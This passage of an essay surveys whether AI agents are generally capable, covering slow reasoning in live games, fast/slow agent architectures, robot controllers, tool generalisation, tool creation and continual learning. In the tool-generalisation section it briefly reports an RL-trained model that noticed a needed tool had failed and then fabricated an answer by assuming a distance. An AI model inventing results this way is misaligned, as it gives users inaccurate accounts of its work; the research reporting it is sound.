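Whether slowness counts against generality depends partly on the definition. Adept's definition, "anything a human can do in front of a computer", includes fighting games and live auctions, so a system too slow for them falls short. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities, so slowness lowers a system's score. ARC Prize counts moves, not seconds, so slowness hardly matters under its measure.

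The best argument for treating slowness as only a practical limit is that it can leave a system's other abilities intact. A chess player who takes two days over each move in postal games may calculate further ahead than anyone at her club and still lose every five-minute game. People would call her slow, but they probably wouldn't say she understands less chess. Similarly, Astra solved 57% of the minigames when they ran 64 times slower, with no change to its network. If it could do as well at normal speed on faster computers, then it mostly lacked speed.

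Jang gives another reason not to confuse intelligence with human speed. A plant's growth looks much more purposeful in a time-lapse film. People may notice intelligent behaviour more readily when it happens at their own pace.

On the other hand, general intelligence is supposed to cover the range of things people can do, and a slow system can't do many of them, such as driving in traffic, catching a falling glass or holding a natural conversation. It would be odd to call each of these a special use and still call the system fully general. The comparison with someone who plays chess by post is also misleading in one respect, because that person can still react quickly enough to cross a road.

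Faster computers would not correct every mistake, either. GPT-5.6 Sol received a screenshot that showed the cancelled cruise. Gemini 3.8 Flash had noted its ten-second limit but still did not keep its reasoning short enough. People adjust how long they think to suit the situation. A driver may spend a minute choosing a route at home but has to pick a lane in a second. Deciding how much thought a situation allows is useful in almost any kind of work, so a model that can't do it lacks a general ability.

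The evidence for this weakness is still limited. In most of these experiments, testers fixed the reasoning effort in advance, so the results partly reflect a setting the model did not choose. Tang and colleagues also relied on a language model to judge which failures came from too much thinking. A system is less general if it fails to match its thinking to the time available, but a delay that disappears on a faster computer seems to be mainly a problem for particular uses.

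### Scripts, reflexes and practice

An agent can also avoid the delay by writing a program that reacts for it. In a further experiment, *Gym-Anything-RT* let models run code that could take screenshots and send the same clicks and key presses. Astra's score in the live games rose from 9% to 31%. For the turning keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key by comparing images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. For a game about a mechanical safe, its script tracked marks on the moving gears and used their motion to time the release of a clutch.

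The benefit depended on how capable the model was. With low reasoning effort, Astra improved from 8% to 14%, and Luna only from 1% to 5%. Code also raised Astra's score on the untimed versions, from 66% to 74%, so some of its gain may come from solving problems better and not just faster. But the gain in the live games was almost three times as large.

People use something similar, because their conscious thinking is also too slow for much of what they do. Jang cites an estimate that the human senses take in about a billion bits a second, of which people consciously perceive about ten. People move their eyes, and adjust their force when turning a page, faster than they can deliberate. Comparing a model's written reasoning with everything a human body does is therefore somewhat unfair. It is fairer to include the model's scripts when comparing it with a person who has reflexes.

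Astra's scripts are more like instruments than reflexes, because reflexes are inborn and Astra wrote the scripts during the attempt. Astra therefore deserves more credit for them than a model does for a harness that people built around it. Its ability to write a suitable program for a keyboard and then for a safe is also some evidence of generality.

Pan and colleagues tried something closer to practice. Between games, the slow GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried other moves from saved positions while the game was paused, and wrote short instructions. One instruction was to release the jump button in Mario before starting another jump. Jev also tried draft instructions at normal speed so that GPT-6.1-sol could revise them. In the final tests, Jev played without further help. After two rounds of this process, its average score on new tasks from the same games rose from 13.51 to 24.19,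 and it improved in all six games.

The practice seems to have been essential. After one round, instructions based only on records of Jev's failures left its score at 13.08, while the full method raised it to 19.35. The instructions also raised the average scores of three other models, though one of them got worse at Tetris and at an obstacle game called Temple. This is a promising way to turn slow reasoning into quick action, but it requires a world that someone can reset, and a car that has hit a wall can't return to a saved position. Pan and colleagues also did not test the instructions in new types of games.

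Scripts, reflexes and practice all depend on preparation, and scripts have so far made up for only part of the delay. With them, Astra's live score rose from 9% to 31%, which closes a third of the gap to the 75% it reached when the games paused. Writing a script also takes time. The minigames allow for that because a player can try again after failing, but a driver who meets ice for the first time can't stop to write a program.

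A script may be better than continuous attention for events that a system can anticipate. For example, a short program can check a train fare every second until Friday and buy the ticket when the price falls below thirty euros, sooner than either the model or the traveller could. But the program responds only to events the model planned for, so it will still buy the ticket if the railway announces a strike for the day of the trip.

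## Systems built to perceive and act at the same time

If a model monitors for changes while another part of the system searches, speaks or moves, the system might detect a strike that a ticket-buying script would miss. Researchers have tried this in voice assistants, games and robots, usually by combining a fast component with a slow one.

### Why a model stops perceiving while it writes

An ordinary harness gives a turn-based model new input only after the model finishes its reply. Until then, only the model's own text is added to the context, so the model misses anything that happens while it is replying.

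Most commercial voice assistants manage turns with voice-activity detection, a separate component that detects when someone is speaking. Goedecke's *Thinking Machines and interaction models* describes ChatGPT's audio mode as either listening or speaking, and taking in nothing from the user while it speaks. The detector can stop a reply when the user starts talking, but a simple one responds to sound rather than meaning, so a user who murmurs "mm-hm" might silence an assistant that should have continued.

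A harness can stop the model after any token, add a new observation and start it again, so the network itself does not require turns to last ten seconds. The practical questions are how often to do this and whether the model or the harness controls the timing.

### Letting tools run in the background

An early approach left these decisions mostly to software. *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Salesforce, describes a hypothetical phone call with an AI travel concierge. The caller asks for a detailed Miami itinerary, which takes about 30 seconds to prepare, and asks about the weather in the meantime. A turn-based assistant would make the caller wait or abandon the first request.

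Their harness is event-driven, which means that it responds to each event as it arrives instead of following a fixed order. It handles the call like this:

1. The model writes a short spoken reply and a request for the itinerary. The harness sends the request, notes its ID number in the *ledger* (the record that the model reads as its context) and doesn't wait for the result.
2. The caller asks about the weather. The harness adds the question to the ledger and runs the model again, which answers while the first request is still running.
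3. The itinerary comes back with the same ID number, so the model can tell which request it belongs to. If the assistant is speaking, the result waits in a queue.
4. Once the assistant has finished, the model reads the result and presents the itinerary.

Each event has a priority, with lower numbers more urgent. By default, the caller's words have a priority of −1 and a tool result has a priority of 1. The caller can interrupt both the model's writing and the assistant's speech, but a tool result can interrupt only the writing. The harness also adds a message every five seconds showing the model how much time has passed.

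The model writes a reply faster than the assistant speaks it, so the harness has to track which words the caller has heard. If the caller interrupts after the third word, the harness deletes the later words from the ledger. Otherwise the model would continue as if the caller had heard them.

For longer jobs, the model can start a second process. It can *fork* the conversation, which gives the new process a copy of the whole ledger, or *spawn* a process that receives only written instructions. Forking uses more context and may distract the new process with irrelevant messages, while spawning works only if the instructions include everything important. The model can also *kill* a process it no longer needs.

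Ginart and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o to this harness and measured response delays under 300 milliseconds. They published sample recordings but no success rates, so the paper shows that the design can run but not how reliably. They also found that models without the extra training sometimes made mistakes when messages arrived out of order.

In this system, the harness monitors input continuously and can interrupt the model sooner. Tool calls run while the conversation continues, but the model itself still works in turns and reads no new input while it writes.

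### Turns of a fifth of a second

In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab previewed a model trained from scratch to take much shorter turns. It receives the latest 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, which can be silence, and repeats. Input and output alternate in one sequence, so the model can detect an interruption while it is still speaking.

Goedecke points out that the model still alternates between reading and writing, like any other language model. It seems to do both at once only because each slice is so short. He also notes that earlier voice models, such as Moshi, already worked this way, and thinks the main technical achievement was doing it with video and a much larger model.

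The new model has to infer from the conversation whether a silent speaker has finished or is looking for a word, because it has no separate component for deciding whose turn it is. Thinking Machines Lab expects hand-built components for such decisions to fall behind as models improve, so it wants to build the ability into the model.

A model that has to respond every 200 milliseconds can't reason for long, so the lab paired it with a slower background model. If the same caller asked for a Miami itinerary, the fast model would acknowledge the request and pass the job to the background model, which reasons and uses tools. The fast model would keep listening and could discuss the weather in the meantime. Results from the background model enter the fast model's context alongside the sound and video, and the fast model works them into the conversation.

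The two designs differ more clearly if the caller breaks in with "sorry, I meant Tampa". The Salesforce harness detects speech, stops the assistant's voice, waits for the sentence to end and then passes it to the model. The interaction model receives the words as the caller says them and can stop as soon as it recognises the correction. But in both systems, a model still has to recognise that the itinerary in progress is useless and arrange for a new one.

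In its own tests, Thinking Machines Lab measured a turn-taking delay of 0.40 seconds and a score of 77.8 on FD-bench v1.5, a benchmark for conversations in which both sides can speak at once. Outside researchers were later invited to submit grant proposals for independent evaluations of real-time interaction.

Slower models still led on reasoning. Goedecke reports that the interaction model scored 76% on BigBench Audio without the background model and 96% with it, just below GPT-Realtime-2. He suspects the background model was added partly to get competitive scores, but he also thinks any model fast enough for conversation needs a way to hand off hard tasks.

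The lab acknowledges that the design has limits. The fast model has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, and the lab's larger models were too slow for this use. Pike describes the same problem in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, where voice applications tend to use rather small models to keep delays short.

Long sessions are also difficult because sound and video keep filling the context window. An hour contains 18,000 slices of 200 milliseconds, so at just ten tokens per slice it would use 180,000 tokens, close to the 200,000-token limit in the earlier example of compaction. Compaction is harder to schedule here, since the model can't stop listening for half a minute to write a summary.

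Similar products have appeared since. In October 2026, Tavus introduced Griffin, a video model that, according to Business Today's *Beyond chatbots*, keeps perceiving while it speaks. AI Central's *Quality Has Been Solved* reports that Griffin works in 320-millisecond slices and received 3.83 out of 5 on a live conversation test that NVIDIA scored independently, compared with 3.92 for people. This is better evidence than a company's own test, but the test covers conversation, so it is weak evidence about tool use. In November, Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced interruptible spoken conversations in the company's ordinary assistant, starting in the United States. The announcement doesn't explain how the system works, and a turn-based model with a speech detector can also allow interruptions.

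### A planner and a reactor in the same game

Conversation benchmarks mix the value of quick reactions with that of a pleasant voice and a good sense of timing. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, isolated the effect of combining fast and slow reasoning by using three games that keep moving:

- In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and returns to the start if a car hits them.
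- In Snake, the player collects apples that disappear after a while, without running into obstacles or the snake's own growing body.
- In Overcooked, the player cooks soup with a partner who acts independently.

Each game moves forward after a fixed number of tokens, as with Tang and colleagues' token clock. If the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, the snake and the pedestrian continue as before, and the cook stands still.

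The AgileThinker system runs two models at once. The planner, DeepSeek R1, reasons at length about the game as it was when the reasoning began. The reactor, DeepSeek V3, answers without long reasoning. Near the end of each step, the reactor reads the current state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses one move. Its instructions include a warning that the planner's advice may be out of date.

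In one game of Snake, V3 alone went for the nearest apple and crashed three moves later. R1 alone worked out that this apple led into a trap, but it was still reasoning when it had to turn. AgileThinker's reactor read the warning about the trap in the unfinished plan and headed for a safer apple.

The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result any of the agents achieved.

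| Tokens per game step | Reactor alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

With plenty of time, the planner alone did slightly better than AgileThinker, presumably because the reactor sometimes overrode a good plan. As time got shorter, the planner's score collapsed, while AgileThinker's fell much less. At 8,000 tokens per step, the reactor alone fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

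Simpler approaches did not work as well. Cutting off R1's reasoning at a limit usually left it without a usable move. Having R1 write a program that played for it worked well in Freeway, where a standard search algorithm can find a safe path, but badly in Snake. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's scripts helped in only some of the live games.

Wen and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, with reasoning on for planning and off for reacting. On hard games at 8,000 tokens per step, the combination averaged 0.55, compared with 0.42 for the reactor alone. At 4,000 tokens, the combination averaged 0.39, slightly below the reactor alone. A plan may therefore not help if it is too incomplete or too old.

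When Wen and colleagues ran the games by the clock, each step lasted six minutes, about as long as their models needed to write 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker still did best in all three games. In Freeway, for example, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.24 for the reactor and 0.12 for the planner. The experiment shows that a fast model benefits from a slow model's unfinished reasoning, but the steps were too long to test whether the pair could play at human speed.

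### Robots that move while they think

Robots must react much faster, and many divide the work in a similar way. A vision-language model takes in images and an instruction, such as "put the red cup in the sink". A motor policy, usually a much smaller network, turns camera images and joint positions into movements. A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movements, and may contain both parts.

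According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), the robot controller Helix runs a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters seven to nine times a second and a motor policy with 80 million parameters 200 times a second. The motor policy issues about 25 commands for each update from the larger model. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), the two rates are closer, at about 10 and 20 updates a second. *UniFS* (2026) describes typical systems as running the slow part one to five times a second and the fast part 20 to 50 times.

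This works because the meaning of a scene usually changes more slowly than the movements it requires, as *Acting While Understanding* (2026) observes. A red cup is still a red cup a tenth of a second later, but the hand has to adjust its path. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026), the slow vision-language model writes a compact summary of the scene into memory, and the motor policy combines the latest summary with fresh sensor readings. The motor policy never waits for the vision-language model, so making that model bigger does not slow down the hand.

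However, the summary can go out of date. The motor policy can follow the cup if someone slides it ten centimetres to the left, but if someone says "no, the blue one", the hand may keep reaching for the red cup until the slow model updates its summary. According to *UniFS*, a large difference between the two rates leaves the fast part acting on old information, while a small difference gives up most of the gain in speed. *Leap-VLA* gives the fast part the age of its information, so that it can learn how much to rely on that information.

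Robots also plan several movements at a time, in a sequence called an action chunk, so that they can keep moving while they compute the next chunk. If a robot carries out 50 movements a second and needs 0.2 seconds to compute a chunk, it must have at least ten movements ready when it starts computing.

But the robot moves during those 0.2 seconds, so a plan based on its starting position begins in the wrong place. A hand moving at 50 centimetres a second would be ten centimetres farther along by the time the new chunk was ready. Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast* describes VLASH, a method that plans from where the robot will be by then. It can estimate this position fairly well from the movements the robot is already set to make. With VLASH, robots completed tasks up to about twice as fast. But it predicts only the robot's position, so the plan can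 still be wrong if someone moves the cup during the computation.

Good timing is not enough for reliable manipulation. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the company's own results. A humanoid robot picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a more dexterous hand, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed in a bulb in only 36%. These figures don't separate errors of timing from errors of grip or perception. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* advises caution about robot demonstrations in general and describes the abilities of robot AI as still very limited.

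Google DeepMind also makes a separate reasoning model that can supervise a motor model. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends this kind of layering for safety. A motor model may be able to lift a pan but fail to detect a child standing underneath it.

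### One system or two?

A sceptic could say that none of these designs produces a single continuous tool user, only a fast system with little understanding that exchanges messages with a slower one that understands more. In Thinking Machines Lab's system, the part that reasons better does not follow the conversation continuously, as the other part does. Helix's two networks share only one fixed-length list of numbers.

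AgileThinker used DeepSeek-V3.2 in both of its roles, so the number of networks doesn't settle the matter. *Leap-VLA* likewise splits one model into a fast half and a slow half, and gives the fast half access to all the context the slow half has stored. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) argues that close connections can cause delays, because a fast part that depends on the slow one's internal features can end up waiting for it. The paper instead pairs two systems that can each control the robot alone and exchange only proposed actions.

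Even simple messages from a planner can help a reactor. Wen and colleagues could not see Gemini 2.5 Flash's private reasoning, so they gave its reactor only the planner's finished output. In Freeway at 4,000 tokens per step, the pair scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the reactor alone and 0.05 for the planner alone. The pair was still far from playing the game well, but it scored more than the other two combined.

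Many builders of these systems cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A person can do both at once. A learner driver on a motorway, for example, reacts to the car ahead while trying to plan for an exit three lanes away. So a system can have separate fast and slow parts and still be a single agent.

The comparison doesn't show that every such pair is a single agent. A driver and a passenger with a map also combine quick reactions with slow planning, but they are two people. Wen and colleagues say they have no evidence that AgileThinker works like the human mind.

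One difference between the learner and the pair in the car is how easily information passes in both directions. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before deciding to, but she notices at once and can drop whatever she was thinking about to find cold water. AgileThinker's planner can't switch like this, and it continues from the old state of the game until it has finished its plan, even if the reactor's newer input already shows that the plan is useless. The Salesforce design handles this better because its model can stop a background job when the caller changes the destination.

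People also turn slow skills into fast ones. With practice, a driver no longer has to think about changing lanes and can plan the route at the same time. The two models in AgileThinker don't change as they play, so the reactor depends on the planner's advice as much in the hundredth game as in the first. The written instructions that Pan and colleagues gave Jev are closer to practice, although they worked them out between games.

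When judging what a system can do, whether we call it one system or two matters less than whether the fast model brings in the slower one at the right time. Goedecke doubts that a fast model will always identify which tasks to hand over, and expects it might have to retract an answer it has just given when a better one arrives. A fast model watching the railway's announcements would likewise have to recognise that the strike affects the ticket, and alert the slower model before the purchase goes through.

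## Specialisation, unfamiliar tools and learning from use

A system that monitors the railway's announcements may have been trained without any examples of a strike. Critics think such gaps matter more than speed. They argue that tool-using systems are skilled only where training included many tasks that software could check, especially coding tasks. In their view, a system that can operate a hundred railway websites can still do only one kind of job, so giving it more tools doesn't broaden its skills.

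### Skill where there was practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that models get good at whatever they can practise, rather than drawing on one general ability. He thinks they have little to practise on for most jobs. The internet is full of writing about negotiation, but most of it is advice and commentary that doesn't record what the negotiators did at each step. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is different because the text programmers write is the work itself. If he is right, a model's skill at coding is weak evidence of its skill at other jobs.

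AI companies supply the missing practice piece by piece. According to Reed, the environment builder Mechanize has an engineer spend about a week on each training environment, each of which fixes a single weakness in a leading model. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of such companies, whose environments train models to navigate a browser or build financial models in Excel. He thinks this approach would be doomed if we were close to a system that learned as people do.

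In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel estimates how much more language leading AI models learn from than people do. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens gets 500,000 times as much. He thinks evolution can't easily explain the gap, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes.

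Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel argues that size alone won't close the gap. Researchers often describe a model's loss with the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants fitted to experiments. In an infinitely large model, the middle term would vanish. If a developer has balanced size and data well, the last two terms are about equal, so the infinite model could reach the same loss with its last term twice as large. With β at about 0.28, D could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Patel's estimate is about ten, far less than 500,000.

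He concedes that this inefficiency may not matter much for business. Many office tasks are common, and a company can train a model on them once and use the result in billions of sessions. A system trained this way, one job at a time, might even satisfy Adept's definition of general intelligence, but it would not satisfy ARC Prize's, because its developers would have supplied training data for each skill.

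The strength of the objection depends on how much practice at one task improves performance on others. Reed acknowledges that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he expects, and researchers can test how well it generalises by changing a model's tools after training.

### Familiar tools that work differently

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave it 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, and replaced all names and phone numbers with random ones so that it couldn't answer from memory. One tool turned a name into coordinates, another turned coordinates into a phone number, and a third turned a phone number into a name. So to find a place's phone number, the model had to get its coordinates first.

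One version of the model learned by imitating correct examples, and another by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each version answered correctly at the end of training.

| Change at test time | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| A different keyword for a tool's inputs | 82% | 92% |
| Irrelevant chat around the request | 75% | 61% |
| Medical tools instead of map tools | 59% | 88% |
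| Reversed order of tools | 40% | 44% |

In the medical task, the model looked up clinics and hotlines instead of places and phone numbers. The tools had new names but fitted together in the same way. In the reversed task, a name led to a phone number, a phone number to coordinates, and coordinates to a name. The documentation described this new order, but both versions of the model often followed the old one. The model seems to have learned a sequence of steps that it could apply to medical lookups but not easily rearrange.

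Reinforcement learning still helped with new arrangements. Before training, Qwen answered only 29% of the ordinary questions and 20% of the reversed ones, and reinforcement learning more than doubled its score even on the reversed tools. Imitation was riskier, as the version trained that way scored 13% on the reversed tools halfway through its training, below the untrained model.

Reinforcement learning was not better in every test. Adding a friendly, rambling message around the same request reduced the accuracy of the version trained this way by 30 percentage points, far more than the move to medicine did. The version trained by imitation lost only seven points, but it was more sensitive to tool names. When the researchers renamed a tool from "get_adult_cost_by_name" to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name", its accuracy fell from 82% to 67%, while the reinforcement learning version stayed at 91%.

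Both trained versions also often answered when they should have refused. In one test, a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it. The untrained model refused to answer 12.2% of the time, but the version trained by imitation refused only 0.2%. The version trained by reinforcement learning usually detected the failure but often made up an answer anyway. In one case, it noted that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Its training had rewarded correct answers to solvable problems, so it hadn't learned when to stop.

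Lv and colleagues corrected this by adding examples of hopeless failures to the imitation training. The refusal rate rose to about 99%, but the other problems improved little. Adding examples of recovery from a misleading tool result helped with similar misleading results but left the refusal rate at 1.7%. This is close to the piecemeal progress that Reed describes. However, training on reworded tool names and descriptions generalised more widely, as it also helped with the reversed order.

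The experiment used one small model with a narrow training set, and leading models have trained with far more tools. When the researchers replaced the distance tool with a real mapping service and retrained the model, they found the same pattern of failures. Transfer can also be uneven in larger models. With the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one new game and 0% on another. But we can't infer from either result how badly the best models of late 2026 would do with reversed tools.

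### Tests from animal research

Animal researchers face a similar problem, because an animal can learn a successful habit without understanding its tool. In the trap-tube test, an animal has to use a stick to push food out of a clear tube without losing it in a trap in the tube's floor. In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli reported that one of four capuchin monkeys had learned to do this. When they turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and could no longer catch the food, the monkey kept avoiding the trap.

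This suggests that the monkey had learned where to push, but not why. In later experiments, however, adult humans also tended to avoid the harmless trap, probably because they lose nothing by avoiding it. Changing the task is more informative if the old habit no longer works.

*Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* pointed out in 2005 that research on animal cognition overlaps with AI research in goals and methods. The study by Lv and colleagues meets the animal researchers' standard in several ways. Some of its tests kept a tool's function but changed its appearance, and others kept the familiar name but changed what the tool did. In one test, a tool that had multiplied ticket prices by 0.5 now multiplied them by 0.1, so a model that relied on habit got the wrong price. The model was not retrained on the changed tools, so the researchers were not measuring a newly learned habit.

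Most AI benchmarks don't apply this standard. An agent can score well on OSWorld, for example, through understanding or through extensive practice. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to meeting the standard, but outsiders don't know which similar games a model has practised. Researchers usually have better records of what their laboratory monkeys have practised. To apply the same standard to a commercial model, a tester would need to know its training history or invent a tool so unusual that the history hardly matters.

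### Making a tool

A system that lacks a tool may be able to write one. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do this. Their method, SMITH, has the same model practise both writing tools and using them:

1. The model sees four questions with their answers, such as small Tower of Hanoi puzzles. It writes a Python program that should solve any question of that kind, with a short description of the inputs the program needs.
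2. A copy of the model tries to answer 16 harder questions with the program. The more it gets right, the larger the reward. Answers that it reaches without the program don't count.
3. In separate exercises, the model answers questions with saved programs. It sees only their descriptions, so a vague description leads to wrong answers.

Because programs are tested on harder questions, the reward favours those that contain a general method. A program that only stored the moves for three disks would fail with seven.

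Tam and colleagues trained the model on 13 types of puzzle and tested it on those and 10 new types. The table compares SMITH with other methods that used a model of the same size.

| Method | Practised puzzle types | New puzzle types |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text, without tools | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Untrained model writes tools | 77.6% | 58.3% |
| ReTool, trained on a larger model's solutions | 92.2% | 63.2% |
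| SMITH | 85.2% | 79.9% |

ReTool did best on the practised types but lost 29 points on the new ones, while SMITH lost only about five. The difference suggests that whether training makes a model a specialist depends on what the model practises. When one model practised writing tools and another practised using them, the pair reached only 58.9% on the new types, so having one model practise both seems to matter.

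SMITH's advantage over other methods is not always this large. CRAFT, which has an untrained model build and search a library of tools, scored 76.5% on the new types and easily beat SMITH on games. More impressively, a model with only 350 million parameters improved from 11.6% to 42.9% on the new types when it used SMITH's programs, and a 30-billion-parameter model did better with them than with programs it had written itself. The programs evidently contained methods that other models could use.

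SMITH's skill also carried over to problems with large tables, although its training included none. It was less successful with questions about images, scoring 42.6%, compared with 56.0% for a model that had learned to write tools from GPT-4.1's examples. Tam and colleagues attribute this gap to visual building blocks that did not appear in SMITH's practice.

All the new puzzle types come from the same collection as the ones the model practised on, and every puzzle has an exact answer. Somebody also has to supply four solved examples before the model can start. A traveller whose train is cancelled because of a strike has no such examples. So SMITH shows transfer between puzzles but doesn't show that a model can recognise which tool an unfamiliar job needs.

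### Whole jobs

Tests of complete jobs address this question more directly. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in October 2025, uses 240 real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human reviewers decide whether a client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, even though the agents had many of the same programs as the freelancers. That was strong evidence at the time that access to tools does not make an agent broadly capable. However, the score is now about a year old and is a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

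In a smaller test from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol performed similarly in a further run on one of the papers.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. But the result fits the specialisation objection quite well. The agents could do the part of the research where software shows whether they have succeeded, but did worse where an experienced person has to judge whether the result is worth having. Reed gives a similar example from programming, where project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

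### How a system can learn from use

People can learn from mistakes on one job and do better on the next, and they get better with a tool by using it, often without being able to say what changed. A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed between releases, so it starts each new job with the same network. *Continual learning* means learning from new experience while keeping what one already knows.

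The simplest substitute is a file of notes, such as one recording that the traveller hates early departures. *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that such notes work like the summaries in compaction, and that newer models use them more successfully. Notes can also mislead a model. The paper reports that Kimi K2.5 treated notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant, and always brought up a note about apples, which Claude ignored.

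Notes suit facts and preferences better than procedures. A system can save procedures in a skill library, a collection of programs that have worked. Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, wrote a short program for each new task, revised it after errors and stored it once it succeeded. Later programs could call earlier ones, so a program for making a pickaxe could use one for collecting wood. Voyager could still use its library when placed in a new world with no belongings. The library let the system do more without any change to the network. However, it can hold only skills that can be written as programs, and the model still has to recognise when each one applies.

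The remaining option is to change the network. A company could collect records of a model's work, pick out what went well and keep training the model on it. The model could then learn things that nobody can put into words, as people do through practice. But the same parameters store many skills, so training on one job can damage others, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The alternative is to retrain from scratch with the new material, but one commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* notes that this is very expensive and getting more so.

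Opinions differ on how hard forgetting is to prevent. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls it "totally curable" with a method he and his colleagues developed. He has co-founded a company to build systems that learn this way, so he has an interest in the claim. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, from May 2026, argues that continual learning researchers long focused on the wrong problems, and that people are still better at continual learning than AI.

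Models that learned successfully from use would be harder to test. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and training models assume that the model stays the same. If a model changes every night, its score on Monday may not apply to the version someone uses on Friday.

### Patel and Lambert on continual learning

Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the lack of continual learning is a huge obstacle to useful AI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks but still hired people, because people got better at them. He thought people were useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements.

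Patel compared the use of notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them, tries once and fails too. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel also found that a coding assistant would undo an improvement after its session was compacted into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

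The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saw the same gap, telling Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever also agreed that continual learning was a major obstacle, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

In Audible's *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the audio version of a newsletter post, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replies that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He thinks existing systems already count as AGI, and that solving continual learning would lead to a new type of AI rather than a better version of the present one. A comment on his newsletter, Interconnects, apparently by Lambert himself, gives the main reason. Because models can learn from what is in their context, it says, more context, computing power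 and tools will produce the same behaviour without any change to the weights.

Another commenter there compares a model that has notes to someone with amnesia who relies on a very long diary. A third mentions a biology student who becomes a researcher ten years later. Besides knowing more facts, she now approaches problems differently and learns faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, in a response published with Patel's essay, takes a position between the two. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and then adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and models are improving at both. He also thinks simple extra training would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than learning on the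 job limits AI systems in most useful work.

Results from 2026 give each side some support. Pan and colleagues gave Jev written instructions similar to Patel's saxophone lesson. These helped far more than we would expect from the analogy, although Jev was still far from mastering the games. Unlike a beginner on the saxophone, a model already has many relevant skills, and a few sentences may be enough to help it use them. Written instructions are less likely to help if the model lacks the skill itself.

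Snorkel AI describes Continual Learning Bench, a 2026 benchmark for this ability. Asawa, one of the researchers behind it, observes that coding agents explore the same project again at the start of each session. A person would have a rough idea of its structure after one or two tasks. In the same work, learning from context still beat more elaborate memory systems. This supports Lambert's view that context is powerful, but it also means that systems built to retain experience do not yet do so very well.

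The evidence so far seems to me closest to Greenblatt's position. A lack of continual learning can't explain why an agent fails at a job that a capable newcomer could do on the first day. It also doesn't make systems useless, since notes can supply many of the facts an employee picks up. It matters more for jobs that people get good at only after months of practice, such as editing for a particular audience, and for definitions of general intelligence that include learning.

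"Fixed" is also slightly misleading, because companies can use what they learn from one model's use to train the next. A line of models can therefore learn from experience even if each release doesn't. One reader who replied to Patel expects these updates to gradually become more frequent, first weekly and eventually daily. But frequent updates would not be enough if each lesson still took thousands of times as many examples as a person needs.

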